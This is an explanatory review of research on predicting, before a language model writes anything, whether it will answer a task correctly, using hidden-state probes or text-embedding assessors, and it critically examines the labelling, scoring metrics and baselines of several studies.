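# Predicting whether a language model will solve a task before it generates an answer

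## What is predicted, from what information, and how predictions are scored

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

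Pre-generation prediction means estimating, before a model writes anything, how likely it is to answer a particular question correctly. A small classifier, trained on questions whose outcomes are already known, makes the estimate. Interest in these predictions is mostly practical. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) timed a model small enough to run on a laptop as it answered medical exam questions. The model took about 10 seconds per question and got 78.8% right when it answered directly, and took 81 seconds and got 86.2% right when it reasoned at length first. Most of the extra time went on questions that the model got right when answering directly or missed either way. An operator who could identify those questions beforehand could skip the long reasoning on them, saving most of the extra time, and could pass the ones the model would miss to a stronger model or a person.

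### The probability of a correct answer

Hong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CIRCE Divines LLM Task Complexity from Constraint Structure*, write the target as

$$p_{m,\pi}(x) = \Pr(\text{a response to } x \text{ is correct} \mid m, \pi)$$

In this success probability, $x$ is the question, $m$ is the model, and $\pi$ is the inference protocol, meaning the prompt wording and generation settings.

The definition should include the model's settings because they can greatly change whether it solves a task. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on the 30 problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They varied its reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much it reasons before answering, and scored the most common of its five answers to each problem. The model solved 40% of the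 problems at low effort, 83% at medium and 93% at high. The weights and problems were the same at every setting, so a predictor fitted to the low-effort outcomes would be badly wrong about the high-effort ones.

An answer counts as correct if the grader accepts it. For trivia, the grader is often a string comparison, which can mark a right answer wrong because of its phrasing. For code, it is usually a set of unit tests.

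Success probability also differs from knowledge, because a model can succeed by guessing. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picked integers from that range at random would be right about three times in four.

Judging an existing answer is a separate task, and in one important respect easier, because the judge can distinguish between attempts at the same question. If a model answers a question five times and gets it right three times, nothing distinguishes the attempts before generation, so the best possible estimate for each is around 0.6. Once the answers are written, a judge can in principle rate the three correct ones high and the other two low. Kadavath and colleagues call the probability that the model will answer the question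 correctly P(IK), for "I know", and the probability that a specific proposed answer is correct P(True). Alkiek and colleagues use both kinds of estimate in one system. The estimate made before generation lets the system skip an attempt that would probably fail, while the later one can only withhold a bad answer that the system has already generated.

### Prefill, hidden states and text embeddings

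A language model first processes all of the prompt's tokens in parallel, in a single pass called the prefill. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list at every token's position, using attention to draw in information from earlier positions. The list at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. In the model used in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), each hidden state has 2,560 numbers.

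Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token of the prompt can draw on the whole prompt. *IntroLM* (Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason the final token's hidden state represents the full input. The model computes its first output token from that state, then generates the rest one at a time, a phase called decoding. A predictor that uses hidden states reads them after the model has processed the prompt (prefill) and before decoding. No token has been sampled at that point, so a given prompt produces the same hidden state on every run.

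The simplest such predictor is a probe, a small classifier or regression trained on the hidden states of a model whose weights stay fixed. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results, which takes no measurable time compared with the prefill.

A text embedding is also a long list of numbers, but it comes from a separate model built to place texts with similar meanings close together. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) compared its probes with predictors that used a 3,072-number embedding from OpenAI. A question's embedding is the same whichever model will answer it, so these predictors can only learn about a particular model from its record of right and wrong answers.

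Researchers call this kind of external predictor an assessor. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) defines it as an external model that predicts another system's performance from features of a task, without running that system. The inputs can include embeddings, ratings of the task's demands, and simple counts of symbols.

A probe needs the model's weights, or at least software that exposes its hidden states, and companies that sell API access to a model generally offer neither. Hong and colleagues could run only the smallest of their four models on their own hardware, so they could test a hidden-state method only on that one. To make a prediction, an assessor needs only the text of the prompt. Both approaches need graded answers from the target model for training, which usually account for most of the expense.

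Either predictor may rely partly on trivial cues. In the code experiment just mentioned, which covered 444 programming tasks, the number of tokens in the prompt alone predicted success better than chance. Careful studies therefore also report a text baseline, a predictor that uses only surface features such as length or word counts.

### Turning answers into labels

Nobody can observe a success probability directly. The usual approach is to have the model answer the question $K$ times, grade every answer, and take the fraction that are correct:

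$$\hat{s} = \frac{\text{number of correct answers}}{K}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\hat{s}(1-\hat{s})}{K}}$$

Three correct answers out of five give an estimated success rate of 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.22, so the result is compatible with a true rate of 0.4 or 0.8. Thirty correct out of fifty give the same estimate with a standard error of about 0.07.

The formula also understates uncertainty when all the answers are correct or all are wrong. Five correct answers out of five give a standard error of zero, but a model with a true success rate of 0.6 on a question would get all five right about 8% of the time.

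The number of sampled answers per question varies widely between studies, mostly because of the compute required. Lugoloobi and colleagues drew fifty answers per question from small models in Alibaba's Qwen family but only five from the larger GPT-OSS-20B. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) used twenty, which gives 21 possible labels from 0/20 to 20/20.

| Answers per question | Standard error if the true rate is 0.6 | Example |
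|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | Lugoloobi and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B |
| 10 | 0.15 | Hong and colleagues |
| 20 | 0.11 | *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* |
| 30 | 0.09 | Kadavath and colleagues |
| 50 | 0.07 | Lugoloobi and colleagues, small Qwen models |

Many studies use a yes-or-no label instead. Majority vote (maj@K) counts a question as solved if the most common of the K answers is right, and pass@K counts it as solved if at least one of them is right. A greedy label records whether a single answer, generated by always taking the most probable next token, is right.

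Majority vote, pass@5 and greedy decoding can give different results for the same question. If three of five sampled answers are correct, the question counts as solved under both majority vote and pass@5. The greedy answer may still be wrong, because choosing the most probable token at every step produces one particular text, which may not end in the most common answer.

Some labels are also more likely than others to change on a rerun. If the model's true success rate on a question is 0.6, five fresh samples include at least one correct answer 99% of the time, so the pass@5 label is nearly fixed. They include three or more correct answers only 68% of the time, so the majority-vote label could flip in up to a third of reruns. If the wrong answers are scattered, two correct ones can be enough to win the vote, which makes the label somewhat steadier. A greedy label is repeatable, at least in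 principle. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used greedy labels, and they note that with random sampling no classifier could predict the labels perfectly. However, a greedy label does not distinguish a question the model nearly always gets right from one it gets right slightly more often than not.

Kadavath and colleagues used success rates to train an ordinary yes-or-no classifier. If 20 of a question's 30 sampled answers were correct, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set. The classifier's loss on these copies is lowest when it outputs a two-thirds probability of "I know".

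### Measuring how good a prediction is

The most common metric is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the predictor gave a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ordering gets 1.

Suppose four questions have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the model answers them right, wrong, right and wrong, respectively. The two successes and two failures form four pairs of one success and one failure. The success at 0.9 scores higher than both failures. The success at 0.6 scores higher than the failure at 0.2 but lower than the one at 0.7. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

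AUROC can be computed only when there are both successes and failures, and it is unreliable when either is scarce. For example, Lugoloobi and colleagues report that probes predict greedy success better than majority-vote success for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with average AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.76 over three benchmarks. They suggest that greedy labels are less noisy. But on MATH, a set of competition problems with 5,000 test questions, the two AUROCs are practically identical (0.837 and 0.838). Most of the gap comes from the 30 AIME problems, where the AUROCs were 0.911 and 0.712. The model solved only two of these problems greedily and five by majority vote, so moving a single problem up or down the ranking would change those AUROCs noticeably. This comparison is therefore weak evidence that deterministic labels are easier to predict, although the idea is reasonable.

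For success rates, which can take many values, the usual score is the Spearman correlation. It ranks the predictions and the observed rates separately and measures how well the two rankings agree, from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. If the four questions above had observed success rates of 1.0, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.0, only the middle two would be out of order, and the Spearman correlation would be 0.8.

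AUROC and Spearman correlation both look only at order. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) also takes account of the probabilities themselves:

$$\text{NLL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left( y_i \log\frac{1}{\hat{p}_i} + (1-y_i)\log\frac{1}{1-\hat{p}_i} \right)$$

In this formula, $\hat{p}_i$ is the predicted probability for question $i$ and $y_i$ is the outcome, either 0 or 1 or an observed success rate. Lower scores are better, and a confident mistake raises the score sharply. The four example predictions score 0.51, while answering 0.5 every time would score 0.69. The Brier score is a similar measure that averages the squared differences between predictions and outcomes. It is 0.175 for the example, compared with 0.25 for a constant 0.5. Randomness in the outcomes limits how well any predictor can score on these measures. If a question's true success rate is 0.6, the ideal prediction of 0.6 still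 has an expected NLL of 0.67.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, the model should correctly answer about 70% of the questions rated at about 70%. To measure calibration, Kadavath and colleagues sort the predictions into ten groups of equal size, take the gap between the average prediction and the actual success frequency in each group, and average the gaps. Good calibration alone is of little use, because a predictor that gives every question the model's overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated on average but can't tell which questions the model is more likely to get right.

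The opposite failure is more common in practice. Dividing the four example scores by ten gives 0.09, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.02. The order has not changed, so the AUROC is still 0.75. But the average prediction is now 6%, although the model got half the questions right, and the NLL rises to 1.33, far worse than predicting 0.5 for every question.

Hong and colleagues tested a predictor for the model Qwen3.8-27B that uses another language model's ratings of each question's demands. Its average AUROC over seven benchmarks was 0.720, so it ranked questions fairly well. Its average NLL was 0.438, slightly worse than the 0.430 of a baseline that always predicted the average success rate in its training data. The predictor is therefore the better choice for ranking questions, but the baseline would have been better for calculating the expected loss from errors.

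The standard way to calibrate a predictor is to use a separate set of questions to fit a non-decreasing curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. Lugoloobi and colleagues use Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, and Alkiek and colleagues use isotonic regression, which fits a step-shaped curve. Some predictors need this conversion before their output is a probability. For instance, the probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues gives a position along a line between the average hidden state for right answers and the average for wrong ones, and they evaluate it only by AUROC. Calibration depends on the new questions resembling those used to fit the curve.

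### Two starting points in 2022

Work on this problem began in two places at about the same time, one inside the model and one outside it.

The P(IK) predictor of Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic takes the inside approach. They took language models of up to 52 billion parameters and added a "value head", an extra output that gives a single number at the last token of the question. They then trained the head on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, using labels from 30 sampled answers per question. This training also changed the weights of the entire model, which training a probe does not do. On held-out trivia questions, the largest version reached an AUROC of 0.864 and was very well calibrated.

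On other kinds of task, the trivia-trained predictor kept some of its ability to rank questions, but its probabilities were often inaccurate. On arithmetic, it had an AUROC of 0.928 but a Brier score of 0.194. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training data cut the Brier score to 0.042. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply a missing word in a passage, the trivia-trained predictor gave low probabilities for almost every passage. Its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5.

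The predictor's estimates changed with the contents of the prompt, although it was not specifically trained for this. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model estimated an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. This suggests that the predictor had not merely memorised which trivia topics are hard.

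The outside approach comes from Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*. They objected that evaluations reduce thousands of individual results to one average and discard the individual results. They proposed using those results to train a model, called an assessor, to estimate the probability of a score $r$ given a description of the system, $\pi$, and a description of the problem, $\mu$. They also suggested that every deployed AI system should come with an assessor. The paper was conceptual, and the evidence for language models came from a companion study by an overlapping group.

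In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) collected results from GPT-3 and a family of Google models on data-wrangling tasks, such as converting dates into a standard format. Each record listed the model's size and type, the number of worked examples in the prompt, some yes-or-no features of the text (such as whether it contained a digit or an @ sign), and whether the output was exactly right. They trained a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, on 194,000 of these records.

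On the GPT-3 test records, the assessor's AUROC was 0.916, close to the 0.929 for GPT-3's own confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to the output it had just produced. The assessor was many orders of magnitude smaller than GPT-3 and made its predictions without running it. Some of the assessor's score was easy to get, because the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 56% with one worked example to almost 90% with ten. An assessor could therefore order many pairs correctly from the number of examples alone. The assessor's probabilities were also less reliable than its ranking. When Zhou and colleagues decomposed the Brier score, the miscalibration component was 0.024 for the assessor and 0.005 for GPT-3.

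## Predicting from the model's own hidden states

Most of the work in building a probe is collecting data. The experimenter runs each training question through the model, saves some of its hidden states, grades the model's answers, and fits a formula that predicts the grades from the hidden states. Lugoloobi and colleagues describe each stage in enough detail to repeat it, and most other studies change only one or two stages.

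### Saving hidden states and grading answers

Chat models receive a question inside a template, which adds special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. In the template for Qwen2.5, five tokens follow the question: a marker that closes the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "assistant" and a second line break. Because these tokens come after the question, their hidden states can depend on the whole question. Lugoloobi and colleagues run the prompt through the model once and save the hidden states at all five positions in every layer.

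Most studies save only the last token's state, but it isn't always the best one for prediction. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the marker that closes the user's turn, four tokens before the end, worked best on both MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning effort, the last token worked best on all four mathematics benchmarks.

The next stage is to generate and grade the answers, which gives each question a yes-or-no label or a success rate. On MATH, the team fitted probes to 6,000 problems, used another 1,500 to choose between the probes, and kept 5,000 for the final test. The corresponding numbers for GSM8K were 4,784, 1,195 and 1,319. LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, was much smaller, with 458, 114 and 341. The team split LiveCodeBench by date, based on each model's release, to reduce the risk that a model had seen the test problems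 in training.

### Three linear formulas

For yes-or-no labels, the usual choice is logistic regression. Write $h_i$ for the hidden state on question $i$ and $y_i$ for the outcome, 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong. The predicted probability is

$$\hat{p}_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in the hidden state, $b$ is a constant, and the function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

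$$\text{NLL}(w, b) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first part is the negative log-likelihood of the training labels, which depends on $w$ and $b$ through the predicted probabilities. The second is a penalty on large weights, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Probes need the penalty because a hidden state often contains more numbers than there are training questions. A linear formula can then usually fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random, and it will do badly on new questions. The labels determine what the probe learns to predict, so the same objective can train probes for properties other than correctness. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses it to detect whether a sentence is grammatical.

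For success rates, Lugoloobi and colleagues use ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus the same penalty:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat{s}_i - w \cdot h_i\right)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

As before, $\hat{s}_i$ is the observed success rate, and $N$ is the number of training questions. The output can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, which doesn't matter if it is used only to rank questions.

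The simplest formula needs no optimisation at all. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues average the hidden states of the questions that the model got right, $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and of those it got wrong, $\mu_{\text{false}}$, and use the line that joins the two averages:

$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad \mu = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_{\text{true}}+\mu_{\text{false}})$$

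Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then $w$ is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A new question with hidden state (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, slightly on the "right" side. The second number has no effect because it is the same in both averages.

This difference-of-means method needs little data. On TriviaQA, about 160 labelled questions were enough for a fairly good direction, and 2,560 did as well as the full training set of 48,540. Fitting a direction to 10,000 stored states took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor.

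The difference-of-means method ignores how hidden states vary within each group. If the states differ greatly by topic and the model is better at some topics than others, the direction between the group averages will partly reflect topic. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, measured this effect on Qwen3-1.7B, for a probe that separates questions the model will refuse from questions it will answer wrongly. The difference-of-means and logistic-regression directions were 63 degrees apart. The difference-of-means direction lay almost entirely along the two directions in which the states varied most, and it reflected the question's topic and how recent its subject was. Linear discriminant analysis, another standard linear method, corrects for this by multiplying the difference of the averages by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix.

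### Choosing one probe out of a thousand

Lugoloobi and colleagues fit a separate probe for every combination of layer, token position and penalty strength. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 28 layers and five candidate positions, and they try eight values of $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 10,000, which makes about 1,100 probes for one model and one benchmark. They keep the probe with the best score on the validation questions. (Their appendix describes a single validation set containing 20% of the training questions, while the main text describes five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data takes a turn as the validation set.)

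The winning probe has the best of 1,100 validation scores, so its score is probably partly luck and tends to be too high. The test scores don't have this upward bias, because the researchers use the test questions only once, after making every choice. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the AUROC on MATH was 0.891 in validation and 0.846 on the test questions. On AIME it fell from 0.867 to 0.679, but the model solved only three of the 30 test problems, so the test figure is based on 81 pairs of a solved and an unsolved problem. On GSM8K the test score was slightly higher than the validation score.

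For yes-or-no labels there is one more stage before the test. Platt scaling takes the probe's raw score $z$ and fits two numbers, $a$ and $c$, on the validation questions:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(az + c)$$

If the probe is overconfident, $a$ is below 1 and pulls the probabilities towards 0.5. The constant $c$ shifts them up or down to match the model's overall success rate. The AUROC does not change as long as $a$ is positive.

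### Results on mathematics and contest programming

In the main comparison, which used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with greedy decoding, the linear probe reached an average AUROC of 0.84 across MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025, compared with 0.64 for TF-IDF and 0.61 for prompt length. TF-IDF counts the words in a prompt and gives more weight to those that appear in few other prompts.

The table leaves out the 30 AIME problems because they make these averages unreliable, and it adds the results for code. The labels are greedy success for mathematics and pass@5 for LiveCodeBench.

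| Model | Benchmark | Linear probe | Word frequencies | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | LiveCodeBench | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | LiveCodeBench | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
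| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | LiveCodeBench | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The probe clearly beats both text baselines on mathematics, but on MATH it beats the word-frequency baseline by about 0.07, much less than the headline figure of 0.20. Results are similar with majority-vote labels, where the probe scores 0.84 and 0.85 on MATH for the two models and the word-frequency baseline scores 0.77 and 0.76.

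On LiveCodeBench, word frequencies predict success nearly as well as the probe for the two Coder models and slightly better for the DeepSeek model. The test set has 341 problems, of which the Coder models solved about 50, so differences of a few hundredths could easily be noise. Word frequencies may work well because the benchmark collects problems from several contest sites that differ in house style and typical difficulty, and a classifier can learn to recognise the site from the wording. The probe's score of 0.91 is therefore less impressive than it looks, because word frequencies alone achieve most of it.

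Prompt length also appears to beat the linear probe on mathematics for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general-purpose model, with greedy AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.68 in the main results. However, the main table may have swapped this model's length score with that of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. It lists 0.61 for the latter, but the appendix gives that model length scores of 0.70, 0.83 and 0.66 on the three benchmarks, which average 0.73. If the scores were swapped, the probe beats length for both models, but its lead for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B shrinks from 0.23 to 0.11.

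The averages for Qwen2.5-1.5B are unreliable. With greedy decoding, the model solved none of the AIME 2025 problems, so AUROC can't be computed for that benchmark. With majority voting it solved one, so the AIME AUROC depends on how that single problem was ranked, yet it counts for a third of the average of 0.85. The average over MATH and GSM8K alone is 0.80.

Success rates are harder to predict. On problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, with 640 for training and 2,975 for testing, the Spearman correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.64 for both Qwen2.5-Math models. Predictions from word frequencies reached 0.47, and predictions from length reached 0.27. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) had already found across 60 models that labels derived from models' performance were much harder to read from hidden states than human difficulty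 ratings.

The models in these results answer directly or after brief reasoning, except for the DeepSeek model, which is trained to reason at length. Probes generally do worse when the model reasons for longer. Training a small neural network (an MLP probe) on the same states brings little or no improvement under ordinary decoding.

### A detailed test on code

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, by the independent researcher Carlo Di Cicco, is much narrower in scope but checks its one result more carefully. Di Cicco ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, and its first attempt passed the unit tests on 178 of them. He took the hidden state at the last prompt token from each of the final eight of the model's 36 layers.

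Each state contains 2,560 numbers, several times the number of tasks. Di Cicco rescales every number to have the same mean and spread. He then applies principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the 2,560 numbers with a smaller set of weighted combinations that together keep 95% of the variation. Finally, he fits a logistic regression with one of five penalty strengths.

That leaves 40 combinations of layer and penalty to choose from, and with so few tasks a single validation set would be small and unreliable. Di Cicco uses nested cross-validation instead:

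1. Split the tasks at random into 80% for training (about 355) and 20% for testing (about 89), with the same pass rate in both.
2. Divide the training tasks into five parts. Train each of the 40 combinations on four parts, score it on the fifth, and rotate until each part has served once as the scoring part.
3. Take the combination with the best average score, refit it on all the training tasks, and score it once on the test tasks.
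4. Repeat the whole process with 50 different random splits and average the test scores.

The layer and penalty for each split are chosen without using that split's test tasks, so the result estimates how well the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, works on new tasks of the same kind.

The average AUROC was 0.881. Di Cicco gives a 95% interval of ±0.008, but this covers only the variation between random splits of the same 444 tasks. The uncertainty for a new set of tasks is larger, about ±0.035 by a standard approximation that uses the AUROC and the counts of 178 successes and 266 failures.

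Prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657, so part of the probe's performance could come from length. To find out how much, Di Cicco used a technique called residualisation. For each number $h_j$ in the hidden state, he fitted a straight line that predicts it from the prompt's length in tokens, $\ell$, and kept only the part that the line did not explain:

$$r_j = h_j - (\hat{a}_j + \hat{b}_j\,\ell)$$

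For example, if one number tends to rise by 0.01 per token, the correction subtracts 1 from it when the prompt is 100 tokens longer than average. Di Cicco fitted the lines on the training tasks only, then trained and tested the probe on the residuals $r_j$. The AUROC fell to 0.842.

Fitting straight lines removes only the linear effect of length, so a probe might still use a nonlinear one. But Di Cicco also trained a random forest, boosted trees and a small neural network on length alone, and none scored above 0.657. Length in any form therefore seems to carry far too little information to explain the score of 0.842.

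Difficulty is a more serious alternative explanation. The tasks are labelled easy, medium or hard, and Di Cicco did not test how well those labels alone predict success. Suppose, for illustration, that each tier had the same number of tasks and the model passed 80% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 10% of the hard ones. Its overall pass rate would be 40%, as in the experiment, and a predictor that used only the tier would have an AUROC of 0.82. A probe that detected only the tier could therefore come close to the observed result.

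Di Cicco also had no baseline that predicted from the wording of the tasks. Lugoloobi and colleagues used word frequencies to get scores of 0.84 and 0.86 for the Coder models, about the same as the score of Di Cicco's residualised probe. The comparison is rough because the models, labels and task selections differ, but it shows that a predictor can score in this range without any information from inside the model.

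The last problem is that Di Cicco stopped every attempt at 1,024 tokens, so a correct solution that needed more tokens would be labeled a failure. He does not report how often this happened. The probe may be partly predicting which tasks need a long response, not just which ones the model can't solve. For comparison, Lugoloobi and colleagues allowed their Coder models 4,096 tokens.

In a second experiment, when an attempt failed, Di Cicco showed the model its code and the error message and let it try again, up to four more times. Only 20 of the 266 failed tasks passed, 14 of them on the first retry. That was too few to study how hidden states change when a repair succeeds, as he had hoped. The low recovery rate suggests that most of the failures were not bad luck, which makes them easier to predict. But the same token limit applied to the retries, so a task that needed a long solution would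 have failed every time.

### Other studies that predict before the first token

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden states predict the success of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They used three sets of mathematics problems and two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For each combination of model and problem set, they built a training set of 10,000 problems and a test set of 1,000, half of them solved, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their probe was a small neural network, and their text baseline was BERT, an older language model widely used for classifying text and a tougher comparison than word counts.

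The probe's accuracy before generation ranged from 60.0% to 76.4%, and BERT's from 53.5% to 69.1%. The probe was more accurate in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. With 1,000 test problems, the smallest gap is within sampling error. Afzal and colleagues also compared layers by test accuracy, so the probe's headline figures are slightly too high if they come from the best layer. As in Di Cicco's experiment, a token limit makes some labels unreliable. Generation stopped at 512 tokens, and Llama's responses to the Olympiad problems averaged 402, so the limit probably cut off a fair number of them.

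On factual questions, the probe's advantage over text baselines seems to depend heavily on the model. Kazei compared probes with the best of four text baselines on three small models, using 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. One baseline used the question writer's category for each item, such as "well-known" or "obscure". The probe for Qwen3-1.7B was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline, and on the obscure questions it was 2.5 points less accurate. The comparison slightly favours the probe because it takes the best of 29 layers but the best of only four baselines, so gains of a point or two mean little.

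The gains were much larger for Llama 3.2 3B. On balanced samples from PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and little-known subjects, its probe beat the best text baseline by 25 points, compared with about 4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. On TriviaQA, Llama's gain was about 21 points, more than twice Qwen3-1.7B's. Model size does not explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model but gained only about 6 points on PopQA.

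Kazei suggests that the cause is post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Meta trained its Llama 3 models to refuse factual questions that they tended to answer confidently and wrongly, and the published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Such training could lead a model to represent whether it knows an answer. About 83% of the gain remained when Kazei left refusals, which count as failures, out of the evaluation, so the gain does not come mainly from predicting refusals. The explanation is still a conjecture, because the models differ in many other ways.

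The highest scores in this literature are probably the least informative. In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the hidden state at the last prompt token of four reasoning models, and predicted which mathematics questions each model would solve with 97% to 99% accuracy. They pooled several benchmarks before splitting the data at random. The benchmarks in their study range from GSM8K, which current models mostly get right, to the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, which these models mostly get wrong. GSM8K questions average 47 words and contain almost no mathematical notation, while those from Humanity's Last Exam average 111 words and contain a lot of it. If the pool included both, a classifier could predict most outcomes correctly by recognising which benchmark each question came from. Zhang and colleagues warn that the signal may partly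 reflect question difficulty.

One of their findings is harder to attribute to recognising the benchmark. Among the questions a model solved, those close to the classifier's dividing line took 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens as those far from it. The classifier never saw response lengths, so its scores must contain some information about how much work a question requires.

*The LLM Already Knows* (2025) trains the predictor differently. It treats text generation as a chain of states, each depending only on the one before, and learns a value function over them. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates the eventual outcome from a given state. Here, it estimates the question's difficulty from the state at the end of the prompt, without generating any output.

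### Where in the network the signal appears

Most studies fit a probe at many layers, so they also show how the signal develops as the model processes the prompt. In all six models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested, probes on early layers did poorly, and performance rose until about the middle of the network, then changed little. The table gives the best single layer in several studies. Some papers count layers from zero and others from one, so the layer numbers could be off by one.

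| Source | Model | Task | Best layer | Layers in model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Trivia | 14 | 32 |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Trivia | 16 | 32 |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | Trivia | 22 | 28 |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Trivia | 76 | 80 |
| Afzal and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 14 and 16 | 32 |
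| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 21 | 28 |
| Di Cicco | Qwen3-4B | Code | 30 | 36 |

Two teams got their best predictions for Llama 3.1 8B from hidden states near the middle of the model, even though one used trivia with a difference-of-means direction and the other used mathematics with a neural network. For the Qwen models, predictions tend to be best about three-quarters of the way through.

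The exact layer matters less than the table suggests, because performance varies so little between layers. In Di Cicco's experiment, the cross-validated AUROC stayed between 0.873 and 0.878 across all eight layers. Layer 30 scored highest in 16 of the 50 splits and layer 29 in 13. Layer 29 was the lowest he recorded, so the true peak for that model could be further down. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Lugoloobi and colleagues selected layer 27 on MATH, 23 on GSM8K and 13 on AIME. When differences are this small, selecting a layer with a modest validation set can lead to almost any layer in the upper half of a network.

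Upcoming refusals are a partial exception. Kazei found that correctness was easiest to predict from the middle layers of Qwen3-1.7B, while the probe for refusals kept improving up to the last layer, where it beat the best text baseline by 7.4 points. The last layer's state directly determines the model's first output token, and this model's refusals nearly always open with "As of my knowledge cutoff". When Kazei translated the probe's direction into a score for each token in the vocabulary, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", so for this model the late-layer probe had learned to predict the first word of the reply.

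## Predicting from text embeddings and other descriptions of the task

For a model available only through a company's API, the practical choice is an assessor. The main decision in building one is how to turn a question's text into numbers. Researchers have tried general-purpose embeddings, ratings of what each question demands, and graphs of a problem's constraints.

### Fitting a classifier to embeddings

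The recipe for an embedding-based assessor is short:

1. Send a set of questions to the target model, grade its answers, and record each one as a success or a failure.
2. Compute a text embedding of each question.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the recorded outcome from the embedding.
4. For a new question, compute the embedding and apply the classifier. The target model doesn't run.

A second target model can share the embeddings, but it needs its own graded answers and its own classifier.

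The classifier is usually a logistic regression, which has the same formula as a linear probe, or a set of gradient-boosted trees. Boosted trees are a sequence of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. They can capture combinations of features that a linear formula misses. For example, a language model might fail on long questions only when they are about law.

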